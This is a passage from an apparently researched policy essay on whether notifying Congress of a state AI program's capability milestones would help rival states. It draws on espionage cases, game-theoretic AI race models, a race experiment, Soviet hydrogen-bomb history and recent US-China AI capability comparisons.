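Harris and Harris (2025) wrote in *America's Superintelligence Project* that all of America's frontier labs were "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party had people or access inside them. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and intelligence professionals. In an earlier investigation, lab insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. One researcher passed on a joke that his lab was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on everything it did. Harris and Harris also argued that China may at times know more about OpenAI's progress than the US government does, since American agencies are not free to spy on American companies.

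The word "all" goes beyond the public evidence. Interviews with worried insiders can show that security was poor, but not that spies had got into every lab. The confirmed cases are fewer and narrower, such as the Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms. Harris and Harris also acknowledged that most labs had improved their security somewhat since 2024. Still, it is easy to believe that a capable foreign service has a source in at least one leading lab, and that would be enough to endanger a state program that hired the lab's staff or built on its models.

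Government agencies are not obviously safer than Congress. In *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the FBI, the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber National Mission Force published a timeline of attacks by QTFY, a Chinese hacking group. In March 2026 the group scanned the US Senate's network for weaknesses but failed to get in. The headline of KSL's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve* nevertheless listed the Senate among the victims. In September 2024 the group used previously unknown software flaws against three Energy Department laboratories, and the timeline does not list that attempt as a failure.

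In November 2026 it emerged that hackers had entered a system that several spy agencies, including the CIA, use to analyze public information. Early signs pointed to China, but investigators did not know who was responsible, according to The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). A source told DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*, that classified systems were unaffected. Because the congressional breaches also involved ordinary email and office networks, none of these incidents helps much in judging whether a classified notice would be safer in the Capitol or in the Pentagon.

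The Manhattan Project is a more direct comparison. Only a handful of legislators knew that the United States was building an atomic bomb, but Soviet intelligence had several sources in the Los Alamos laboratory, including the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass. Keeping the project secret from most of Congress did not stop them. Fuchs was still trusted in 1946, when he attended a conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos, and the British authorities did not arrest him until 1950.

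Even an excellent source can pass on a bad idea. The physicist Hans Bethe argued in 1952 that the hydrogen bomb design under discussion in 1946 was almost the opposite of the one that later worked. If Fuchs had passed it to Moscow and the Soviets had acted on it, Bethe wrote, they would have wasted a lot of effort. A rival that stole an AI program's early research notes might waste effort in the same way. A capability notice is less likely to mislead a thief, because it reports what has already worked.

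### What a rival would gain from the notice

Let a be the chance that a rival learns of a milestone from its existing sources, and b the chance that it learns of the milestone through Congress. If the two are independent, notifying Congress raises the rival's overall chance of finding out by b(1 − a). If b is 10%, the increase is 10 percentage points when the rival has no other source, 5 when a is 50%, and 1 when a is 90%.

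This is awkward for both sides. Defenders who cite Harris and Harris are in effect arguing that a notice adds little risk because the program's security is bad. If the government builds the isolated, well-guarded facility that Harris and Harris recommend, a falls and the notice adds more risk. Critics can't rely on the danger of espionage through Congress without first showing that the program has kept spies out.

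The formula also treats the milestone as a single fact, whereas a notice may contain up to five kinds of information:

| In the notice | Rival with a source inside the program | Rival with no source |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Almost nothing new | Confirmation, and a reason to look harder |
| Level reached | A check on what the source reported | Probably the most important news |
| Training method | Little, since the source can supply more | A great deal, unless the notice omits it |
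| Plans | Possibly a great deal | A great deal |
| Dates | Little | The program's pace, after two notices |

An infiltrated program may still have secrets to lose, mainly the government's plans for using its AI. An engineer who can copy the model may not know whether the president intends to use it against a foreign power's networks, but a notice to legislators might include that. A rival that already has the model could then learn the plans by spying on legislators or their staff.

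Confirmation of the capability level reached is also valuable to a rival, which might hesitate to spend billions on one engineer's word. Intelligence services worry that a source is mistaken, boasting or under the other side's control, and an official document from a different branch of government could resolve those doubts.

A notice could help a rival with no source find one. Senator Gillibrand's bill would put names in each deployment notice. Legislators need those names to hold anyone responsible, but a recruiter with a fake consulting firm could use the same list. Officials could give the names to the committee separately, or identify people by office in the notice.

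### What safeguards can and can't stop

In a secure reading room, readers leave their phones outside, read a numbered copy and hand it back before they go. Under that rule Wheeler would have read his six pages in the committee's offices and had no papers to lose on the train. A ban on copies, enforced by computers that don't accept USB sticks, would also make it harder for an aide to do what Guo did. Storing the notice on a separate network with no internet connection would keep it from someone who had only broken into staff email.

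None of these measures stops a reader from remembering what a notice says. "The system can now do AI research unaided" is only eight words long, and a recruited aide could memorize it in any reading room. Reading rooms therefore give the least protection to the fact that a milestone has been reached, which every capability notice has to contain. They work better for long technical material, though not always. Wheeler later summarized his lost pages in five short points, including that compression was useful and that heating by radiation was a way to achieve it. Leaving the method out of the notice is safer than including it and restricting where the notice can be read.

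Access logs record who opened a document and when. They can expose an aide who keeps reading files unrelated to his work, and they may deter a nervous one. But a spy whose job includes reading the notice leaves an entry that looks like everyone else's. Investigators know to check the log after a leak, but nobody has a reason to check it after an undetected theft unless reviewing logs is routine.

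Even with guards and isolated networks, a spy could learn that a briefing is taking place from a legislator's calendar or a crowd of aides outside a secure room. Holding briefings on a regular schedule would help, because a meeting would then be less of a sign that the program had reached a milestone. A rule against naming the program in ordinary email would also help, but it would depend on a couple of hundred busy people never making a mistake.

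Strict handling also tempts people to get around it. In 1953 a top-secret paper had to travel with an armed guard, but one marked "secret" could go by registered mail. Wheeler's six pages, perhaps the most important technical part of a top-secret history, went to Princeton marked "secret". Today, a committee aide who has to cross the Capitol grounds and surrender his phone to check one figure may email a colleague instead.

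## Models and an experiment on how a race changes when capabilities become known

Critics of broad notice expect a rival state that learns of a milestone to speed up and cut corners on safety. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of technology races that help show when a rival would do this and when it might relax instead.

The models start from a tradeoff between safety and speed. A government with a system that can do AI research unaided could spend six months looking for hidden flaws, or it could put the system to work on a successor at once. Testing lowers the chance of a disaster but uses computers and researchers that could otherwise work on the successor. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, relate this to the "safety tax", the extra cost of deploying an AI system that is aligned with human values instead of an equivalent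 one that isn't. The tax can be small for a product like a self-driving car, whose maker has to be careful anyway because few people would buy one that kept crashing. Where the tax is large, competition can make a state unwilling to accept it.

### A race between two states

The model that bears most directly on capability notices comes from Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Two states compete to be the first to build a powerful military technology. Each has a research capability, x, that it cannot change during the race. It chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety costs speed one for one, so the state's performance in the race is

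k = x − s

The winner deploys the technology, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both states equally. If the winner's safety s is 0.8, the chance of disaster is 20%.

Better performance makes winning more likely, but luck also plays a part. The chance that state 1 wins is

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

where m is decisiveness, which measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.5 wins 73% of the time at m = 2, 95% at m = 6 and 99% at m = 10.

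A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − η, where η (the Greek letter eta) stands for enmity. At η = 1 a state regards its rival's victory as no better than a disaster. State 1's expected payoff is then

s₁ × (chance that state 1 wins) + (1 − η) × s₂ × (chance that state 2 wins)

Suppose that two equally capable states with an enmity of 0.9 both choose a safety level of 0.8, so each has an expected payoff of 0.44. If one of them cuts its safety to 0.6, it gains a lead of 0.2. At m = 2, this raises its chance of winning to only 60%, and its expected payoff falls to 0.39 because disaster is more likely. At m = 10, the same cut raises its chance of winning to 88% and its expected payoff to 0.54. But the other state has the same incentive. If both cut their safety to 0.6, neither gains a lead, each state's expected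 payoff falls to 0.33, and the chance of disaster doubles to 40%.

When two states know that they are equally capable, the payoff formula implies that they keep cutting safety until s = 2/(mη), or choose full safety if this value is above 1. At m = 10 they end up with safety of 0.22 and a 78% chance of disaster, while at m = 2 they choose full safety and take no risk.

Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low while researchers are still searching for an approach that works, and high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. By that test, a race to train a larger version of a familiar model is decisive, and a race to find the first system that can do research unaided is much less so. States act on how decisive they believe the race is, so an exaggerated belief that success is close can be dangerous by itself. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026),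 which compares racing with a moratorium on superintelligence, uses the same formula with 1/σ in place of m, where σ is the level of technological uncertainty.

### Secret and public capabilities

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three levels of knowledge. Under ignorance, neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. Under private knowledge, each knows only its own, which is roughly the position of two well-guarded secret programs. Under public knowledge, each knows both.

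When each state knows only its own capability, a weak state cuts safety because it will probably lose otherwise, while a strong state can be careful and still probably win. When capabilities are public, safety depends on the gap between the states. Both cut safety to get ahead if they learn that they are close. They are more careful if they learn that they are far apart, because the laggard would gain little by cutting safety and the leader does not need to.

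Decisiveness (m) determines which effect is larger. In the main example, where capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. As m falls from a high level, close rivals who know each other's capabilities soon find that cutting corners no longer benefits them, and both become more careful. Under private knowledge, they adjust more slowly.

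At m = 6, a lead of 0.5 already wins 95% of the time, so a race has to be quite decisive before openness becomes the greater danger. This gives some support to the case for notifying legislators. But Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge helps in the early stages of research, while private knowledge is safer in the final stages or in a well-established field. Legislators will probably care most about the late milestones, and the model gives the strongest reason to keep those from rivals.

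In the model, ignorance is always at least as safe as private knowledge, because a state that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind has less reason to take risks. A government could hardly act on this result, since it would have to stop evaluating its own systems. Evaluators also find flaws that cause disasters, a benefit the model leaves out.

An older model is the usual source for the claim that information makes races more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, assumed that the team with the best performance always wins, which is what happens in the later model as m goes to infinity. They concluded that danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Their formulas give a more mixed picture. The table shows the chance of disaster that they imply for two teams:

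| Enmity and range of capabilities | Ignorance | Private knowledge | Public knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Most of the danger appears when teams learn their own capability. Making that knowledge public has a smaller effect, and in the first row it makes the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues noted this exception. They advised encouraging teams to share more when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking, and to keep their knowledge secret when enmity or the relative importance of capability is high. A government that fears a rival enough to run a secret AI program is probably in a high-enmity race, so on this model the critics have a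 modestly better case.

### Laggards

In both models, a close race is the most dangerous kind when capabilities are public. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, get a different result by modeling a race over many periods. In each period, a state can deploy the technology with the knowledge it has, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and perhaps learn to make the technology safer. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk. Each state always knows the other's level.

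Two states that are level can often be somewhat cautious, because each has a fair chance of winning without a gamble. A state that is far behind gives up. The dangerous case is a trailing state that strongly wants to avoid losing and has a crude version of the technology that might work. It may deploy this version before the leader can finish, and the leader may take more risks to deploy first.

Under certain conditions, the result depends only on enmity multiplied by the chance that deploying the crude version would settle the race. A race with a laggard is more dangerous than a tied one if this product is above a threshold, and less dangerous if it is below. If the product is low enough, neither state takes any risk. The effect of a leaked milestone would therefore depend on which rival learns of it. A bitter rival that finds itself slightly behind is more worrying than one that is far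 behind, and perhaps more worrying than an equal.

Stafford and colleagues also consider a world in which great powers can no longer keep secrets from each other. Hostile states might reach the same level of knowledge and become more careful. But states that were too far behind to compete could become capable enough to gamble, and a state with a temporary lead would have a reason to use it quickly.

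The model also points to a problem with including test results in a notice. In one example, with enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version whenever the risk of disaster is below about 17% per attempt. Between 17% and 20% the laggard can hold back, and above 20% the leader can as well. If a rival believed the risk was 21% and then read in a stolen notice that it was 15%, it might lose its reason to wait. News that a system is safer than expected can therefore increase the total danger if it leads states to deploy a version they had been afraid to use.

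### When only the rival knows

If China obtains a leaked or stolen American capability notice, it learns how far the United States has got, but the United States learns nothing about China. The models above don't cover this case, because they compare races in which both states know each other's capability with races in which neither does.

The assumptions of Armstrong and colleagues make it possible to work out a simple case. Suppose that the better performer always wins, enmity is 0.9 and the leading state has a capability of 1. Under private knowledge it chooses safety of 1/(1 + 0.9), or 0.53. If a spy steals its notice and it never finds out, it will go on choosing 0.53. The rival can then calculate exactly how much safety it must give up to win. The table gives the chance of disaster for three possible rivals:

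| Who knows the other's capability | Rival at 0.9 | Rival at 0.6 | Rival at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Both states | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| Only the rival | 57% | 87% | 47% |

The rival at 0.6 must cut its safety to about 0.13 to win. It does so because a 13% chance of a safe victory is worth 0.13 to it, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.05. It closely resembles the frustrated laggard that worries Stafford and colleagues. The rival at 0.4 cannot win even with no safety, so it gives up. If both states knew this, the leader could relax and the chance of disaster would fall to 33%. The theft brings no benefit because the leader does not know.

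With capabilities spread between 0 and 1.44, the theft raises the chance of disaster from 49% to 60%, averaged over every case in which the state whose notice is stolen is ahead. If the rival finds that it is ahead instead, it relaxes, and the chance falls to 30%. These figures exaggerate the effect, since a real race involves luck and a rival that has stolen one notice would not know its enemy's performance so exactly. Still, they make it hard to cite the benefits of public knowledge as a reason not to worry about espionage. A leak to the press differs from theft because the leader knows it has happened and can respond.

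The models also treat capability as fixed. Jensen and colleagues criticize the earlier work for this because AI developers have to hire researchers and buy computing power in competitive markets. A rival that stole a training method would gain capability as well as information. If both states know both capabilities and the method raises the rival's from 0.4 to 0.9, the chance of disaster in the table rises from 33% to 89%.

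A rival could also respond by spending more, the reaction that critics of broad notice discuss most. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that budgets are fixed and that no state can join or leave the race, so their results cannot show whether a rival would spend more. For later research, they suggest a model in which states choose how much to spend and staying out may be the best choice.

The number of competitors does matter in a newer model from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). Firms divide their resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical market size, they race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. If states behaved the same way, a leak that drew a third government into a race between two could be more harmful than one that only made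 an existing rival hurry. However, the model is about market structure and does little to explain how firms react to news of each other's progress.

### Secrecy and mutual restraint

Secrecy can make a race more dangerous if the competitors would otherwise agree to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two AI firms that can race ahead of safety research or keep pace with it. A firm that races ahead earns more, but exposes both firms to a disaster that would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

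The two firms can hold back without a treaty. Each can go slowly as long as the other appears to be doing the same, and start racing if it discovers that the other has cheated. This threat works less well when firms hide their newest systems, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. If racing is only slightly dangerous, the firms race however short the delay before hidden capabilities become visible, and if it is very dangerous, they can hold back however long the delay. At intermediate levels of danger, they can keep holding back only if that delay is short enough.

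That limit can be short. Suppose that profit and discount rates match one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, and that the risk of disaster is constant once firms get ahead of safety research. If an all-out race would last ten years on average before a disaster, firms can sustain restraint with up to about two years of secrecy. If it would last twelve and a half years, the limit falls to about eight months, because firms have less to fear from cheating. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a period of secrecy that is harmless in one race may ruin cooperation in another.

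Firms eventually have to release a product, which reveals their capabilities to rivals. A state AI program may never deploy its systems in public, so its rivals could remain unaware of its capabilities indefinitely. This supports deliberately giving rivals some information on a schedule, if they do the same in return. It is a much weaker argument for tolerating leaks, because a government can't count on a leak to happen in time, and its rival's secrets may not leak at all.

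### An experiment with human players

Real people may not behave as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of online participants play companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved a player one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 units, and tied players split it.

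A player who won or tied could still lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. For example, a player in the 90% group who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds faced a 60% risk. Players chose Unsafe often in all three groups.

Before collecting their data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general appetite for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither. They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. These later findings are exploratory, so they are more likely to be flukes than findings predicted in advance would be.

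The clearest pattern was that players tended to copy their opponent's previous choice. In one of the two main versions of the statistical analysis, an opponent's Unsafe choice in the previous round multiplied a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.9 (a coefficient of 0.64). A player who would otherwise have had an even chance of choosing Unsafe would choose it about 65% of the time. The coefficient was 0.61 in the other version, which accounted for each player's first move.

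The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by 27% in one version of the experiment and 34% in the other. Only the second figure was statistically significant, and barely (p = 0.048, against 0.113 for the first). By contrast, the estimates suggest that players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent were more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. Both patterns have weaker support in the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, where neither the opponent's last move (p = 0.057) nor position (p = 0.064) had a statistically significant effect by the usual standard.

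The experiment can't show what happens when a hidden lead becomes known, because all players could see their opponent's moves and progress throughout the game. This is its main limitation for the dispute over capability notices. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster might hurt both sides. And people playing for small sums online have much less to lose than a government does.

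Even so, the copying suggests that a rival may react to a program's conduct as well as its progress. If a leaked notice showed that the program had skipped its safety tests, a rival might skip its own. A notice that described strict testing might have the opposite effect, although Stafford and colleagues' warning about reassuring test results would still apply. Fernández Domingos and Han do not claim that one player's move caused the next, because each choice depended on everything both players had done before.

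Governments in a future race may also take advice from AI. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports a version of the same game with advanced language models as players. The models followed more extreme policies than people did, so a government that relied on their advice might react more sharply than the human participants did.

### News that something is possible

In all of these models, states or firms already know there is a prize and have begun competing for it. None covers a government that thought the prize was out of reach until a first notice showed otherwise.

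The closest concept in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues is ignorance, in which a state does not know whether its resources contribute to progress at all. One could also treat news of a first success as an increase in m, since the rival would now expect its efforts to make more difference. When capabilities are private, a higher m always makes disaster more likely unless the risk is zero, so this reading supports the critics. But m is fixed in the model and equal for both states, while such news might change only one state's view of the race.

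The news could also discourage a rival. If the rival learned that the system existed and would take ten years to copy, it might negotiate or put its money elsewhere. A rival that heard only that a program had reached a milestone would know that success was possible but not how far behind it was, and might well assume it could still catch up.

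## What rivals did when they learned of past milestones

When a government learns of a rival's milestone, it may stop doubting that the thing can be done, it may get a hint about which method works, or its leaders may decide to put money and people into something they had neglected. The Soviet Union reacted to American nuclear weapons in all three ways, but years apart, so each reaction can be examined separately.

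### The hydrogen bomb

In a televised debate about atomic secrecy on November 1, 1949, Senator Edwin Johnson, a Colorado Democrat on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, argued that scientists were too eager to talk. As an example of what they might give away, he said they were trying to make a "superbomb" with a thousand times the effect of the Nagasaki bomb. Wellerstein (2021), in *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold*, thinks this was a rambling attempt to win an argument rather than a planned leak. The remark got little attention until the *Washington Post* put it on the front page on November 18.

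American officials had been arguing in secret about a hydrogen bomb since they detected the first Soviet atomic test that September. J. Robert Oppenheimer and a committee of scientific advisers had opposed a crash program in late October. Nobody yet knew how to make the bomb or whether it would work, so Johnson had disclosed a plan rather than a capability the program had reached.

The disclosure affected American policy before it affected Soviet policy. Truman told David Lilienthal, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, that after so much public talk he had no alternative but to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. Wellerstein concludes that the leak probably forced Truman to act. Truman may also have been softening the news for Lilienthal, who opposed the bomb, when the National Security Council had recommended it. On January 31, 1950, Truman announced that work would continue on "the so-called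 hydrogen or superbomb".

In *The Race Accelerates*, German Goncharov, a physicist at the Russian nuclear weapons institute, uses Soviet documents to recount the Soviet side of the story. The committee in charge of the Soviet atomic project met to discuss a Soviet hydrogen bomb within four days of Truman's directive. On February 26 the Council of Ministers ordered work on two designs. The favored one, the Layer Cake, was to weigh no more than five tons and explode with the force of a million tons of TNT, and a model was to be ready for testing in June 1952. A separate order that day organized the production of tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen that both designs would use.

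On February 3, Moscow radio dismissed the American bomb as "a myth intended for export", according to *American Atom Weapons*, a newspaper report from that week. The broadcast was a very poor guide to how the Soviets actually reacted.

Soviet leaders had known about the idea for more than four years before Truman's announcement, although the dates make it look as though the announcement caused the decree. *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction* (Goncharov, 1997) shows that spies had supplied part of the American theory by September 1945. The next month, the physicist Marcus Oliphant said publicly in Birmingham, England, that it was now possible to make a bomb a hundred times as powerful as those used against Japan. Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the Soviet project, sent a physicist to ask Niels Bohr whether this was true. Bohr thought that a superbomb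 made of some new substance was "unreal".

Beria's scientists did little about the reports, though they did not dismiss them. In December 1945 they heard a paper on the subject and ordered some measurements of nuclear reactions. A small group of theorists began work in June 1946. Nearly all other effort went into the ordinary atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union did not yet have.

By 1950 the Soviet Union had a high-priority hydrogen bomb program. The Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014) credits the successful atomic test of August 1949, not Truman, with inspiring it. This is plausible, because the test freed people and laboratories for the next project. But it doesn't explain why the committee waited five months after the test and then took up the subject in the week of Truman's announcement.

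Truman's announcement probably brought forward a decision that the Soviet leadership would have made fairly soon anyway. The decree relied on two groups of theorists who had been working since 1946 and 1948, and officials would have struggled to draw up such detailed orders from nothing in 26 days. Johnson's part is harder to establish. His remark came three months before the Soviet meeting and mattered mainly because it pushed Truman toward a public decision. Without it, Truman might have approved the same work secretly. The Soviets might then have taken longer to find out, since their spy Klaus Fuchs had left Los Alamos in 1946.

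Stalin decreed that the Layer Cake bomb be tested by June 1952, but the physics took longer than he had allowed. The Soviets tested it in August 1953, 14 months late, and it produced about 400 kilotons, less than half of what the decree had demanded.

### When proof of success gives away the method

Neither the Layer Cake nor the other Soviet design, the Tube, led directly to the most powerful hydrogen bombs. Those have two stages, in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate container of fusion fuel. By 1948, Soviet intelligence had an early design from Fuchs that used this principle, but Soviet scientists did not recognize that it contained an important part of the method. They thought his arrangement too complex, made it their backup and never analyzed it.

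On November 1, 1952, the United States tested Mike, a two-stage device that exploded with the force of ten million tons of TNT. A month later Beria told his scientists that the Americans had apparently tested devices "of this type", by which he seems to have meant the Layer Cake, the design they were developing. He demanded that they make every effort to finish it. News of the American test thus strengthened the Soviet commitment to a design that was different from Mike.

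By the time of the next big American test, Bravo, on March 1, 1954, Soviet theorists had shown that their Tube design could not work and had come to doubt that they could make their Layer Cake design much more powerful. Goncharov explains that Bravo convinced them the Americans had found an effective technique, which could only be a two-stage one. Within about two months they had worked out compression by radiation. They tested a bomb based on it on November 22, 1955, less than 21 months after Bravo.

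Goncharov worked at the institute whose achievements he describes, so he may understate what his colleagues got from spies or from studying American tests. He writes that they used "all the available information" but doesn't list it. Still, his account shows how proof that something is possible can point to a method. A rival with ten equally promising ideas, one of which must be right, still has only a 10% chance of picking it after hearing that someone has succeeded. If the rival has already ruled out nine, it can infer from the same news that the tenth works.

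This weakens the protection a government gets by leaving the training method out of a capability notice. The omission works well against a rival that has no idea how to proceed, but less well against one whose researchers read the same papers, use similar techniques and have only two or three ideas left to try.

### What silence gives away

Secrecy can reveal a program. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an army lieutenant, looked through recent foreign journals and found that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on an atomic bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to urge him to start a Soviet program. The army recalled him from the front in 1943, after spies had confirmed the Western work, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

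Flyorov was right, but his letter may not have changed much. *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, attributes the Kremlin's change of mind to intelligence reports that began to arrive shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941. Soviet leaders had assumed that nobody could build such a weapon in the foreseeable future, and the reports suggested otherwise. According to an archive's summary of a letter to Beria from Kurchatov, the physicist who directed the Soviet project, both scientists and spies prodded Stalin into starting a small program in late 1942 or early 1943.

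Flyorov could infer from the missing articles that a program probably existed, but not what it had achieved. A state AI program that hired dozens of well-known researchers, all of whom then stopped publishing, would reveal its existence in the same way, but not what its systems could do. A capability notice would add that information.

Rivals can learn from silence only when it is a change. Nuclear physicists had published freely until the war, so their silence was noticeable. AI companies already keep many of their best methods secret, so a foreign analyst might notice little difference if some of their staff moved to a government program.

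### The missile gap

A government that keeps its capabilities secret may also seem stronger than it is. In the late 1950s many American politicians and officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in building intercontinental missiles, and Soviet leaders' boasts encouraged this belief. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960.

The first successful Corona spy satellite mission, in late August 1960, reduced the uncertainty about Soviet missiles. But Day points out in *Of myths and missiles* that American intelligence did not get definitive proof until late 1961 that Siberia was not full of them. By that fall Kennedy had received estimates showing that the missile gap was a myth, as Bird describes in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on how technology settled the question.

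In March 1961 Kennedy asked Congress for more money for Polaris submarines and Minuteman missiles, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. Fear of a Soviet lead made the early requests easier to defend, so the Soviet Union contributed to the American buildup by hiding its weakness. That fear doesn't explain the whole buildup, because most of the Minutemen entered service after Kennedy knew that there was no missile gap, and the armed forces and their suppliers had other reasons to want them.

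A state AI program that has stalled could be in the same position. If rivals know that it exists but not how it is doing, they may assume it is advancing quickly. Leaked milestone notices would add to the problem, because they report only successes. Suppose that a program reaches three milestones in its first year and none in the next two. A rival that had only the first three notices might expect six more over those two years, but one that also had a routine report of "no change" would not. Regular reports to legislators would at least create such a document, although a government that likes to look strong may not mind if its rivals overestimate its program.

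### How quickly rivals have matched AI capabilities

Epoch AI, a research organization, measures the gap between American and Chinese AI by combining many tests into one index and calculating how many months Chinese models took to reach scores that American ones already had. It has similarly compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download, and puts the recent difference at eight points on its index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Stanford University's annual AI Index compares American and Chinese scores directly, and Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) summarizes the results.

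| Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and US models (Epoch AI) | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight and closed models (Epoch AI) | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Best Chinese and US models (Stanford, in Business Today) | March 2026 | US lead of 2.7% |

The open-weight figure is only a rough guide to the Chinese gap, but the best open-weight model this summer was Chinese. Stanford's researchers concluded that the gap had "effectively closed" and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. On Epoch's index, however, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a small difference in scores can correspond to several months of work. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the gap at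 around 3%.

The estimated gap in months between Chinese and American models depends on the method. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model seldom exactly matches an American one's score. Suppose American models scored 140 in January and 150 in April, and a Chinese model scored 145 in July. The gap is six months if measured from the January model and three if measured from the April model. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines to both countries' scores and compare those.

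A general index can also hide a much larger gap in the ability a legislature cares about. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in software, and declined to release it to the public. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* warned that this ability could be used against banks, hospitals and power supplies. A commentary in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* observed that Anthropic had told the world what the model could do while refusing to release it. For a foreign government, the announcement was much like a leaked capability notice, which would state the level reached without giving access to the system.

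About three months later, on July 16, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. It was probably the most capable Chinese model, according to Chris McGuire in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). Moonshot claimed it was comparable to the best American models on the market. British and American government evaluators tested its hacking ability within a week and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while top American models, which the evaluators did not name, averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

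Another Chinese model, from Zhipu AI, came closer on a narrower skill. Security researchers found that it matched the latest American models at finding software bugs but lagged behind them on other tasks, according to OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race*. This is compatible with the Kimi K3 result because one of the tests given to Kimi K3, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, which is a different skill from finding the flaw. A rival could therefore reach a milestone defined as "finds serious bugs" months before one defined as "breaks into systems".

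None of these figures shows how much an announcement speeds up a rival. Moonshot had probably done much of its work on Kimi K3 before it heard of Mythos, and the Chinese labs would have kept improving even if Anthropic had said nothing. Measuring the effect of the news would require knowing how fast they would have moved without it.

The Chinese government reacted more slowly than the Soviet government had in 1950, at least in public. Months after the Mythos announcement, The Next Web reported that Beijing was anxious about the model and was preparing a response but had not yet acted. The Moscow broadcast of 1950 is a reason not to conclude too much from this apparent delay, since the Chinese government could give orders to a laboratory as secretly as Stalin did.

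OpenAI gave rivals more information when it announced o1 in September 2024. It explained that reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, had taught the model to reason at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, in January 2025. In February, by Stanford's measure, R1 briefly matched the best American system. DeepSeek was already working on such techniques before OpenAI's announcement, so the announcement may have mainly confirmed that they were worth pursuing on a larger scale, much as Bravo did for the Soviet theorists.

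### Learning from a rival's outputs

Chinese companies have had another way of catching up, called distillation, that a secret program would deny them. In distillation, developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They might send a rival's system a million questions, collect the answers and train their own model to give similar ones. They don't need to see the stronger model's weights or know how it was trained.

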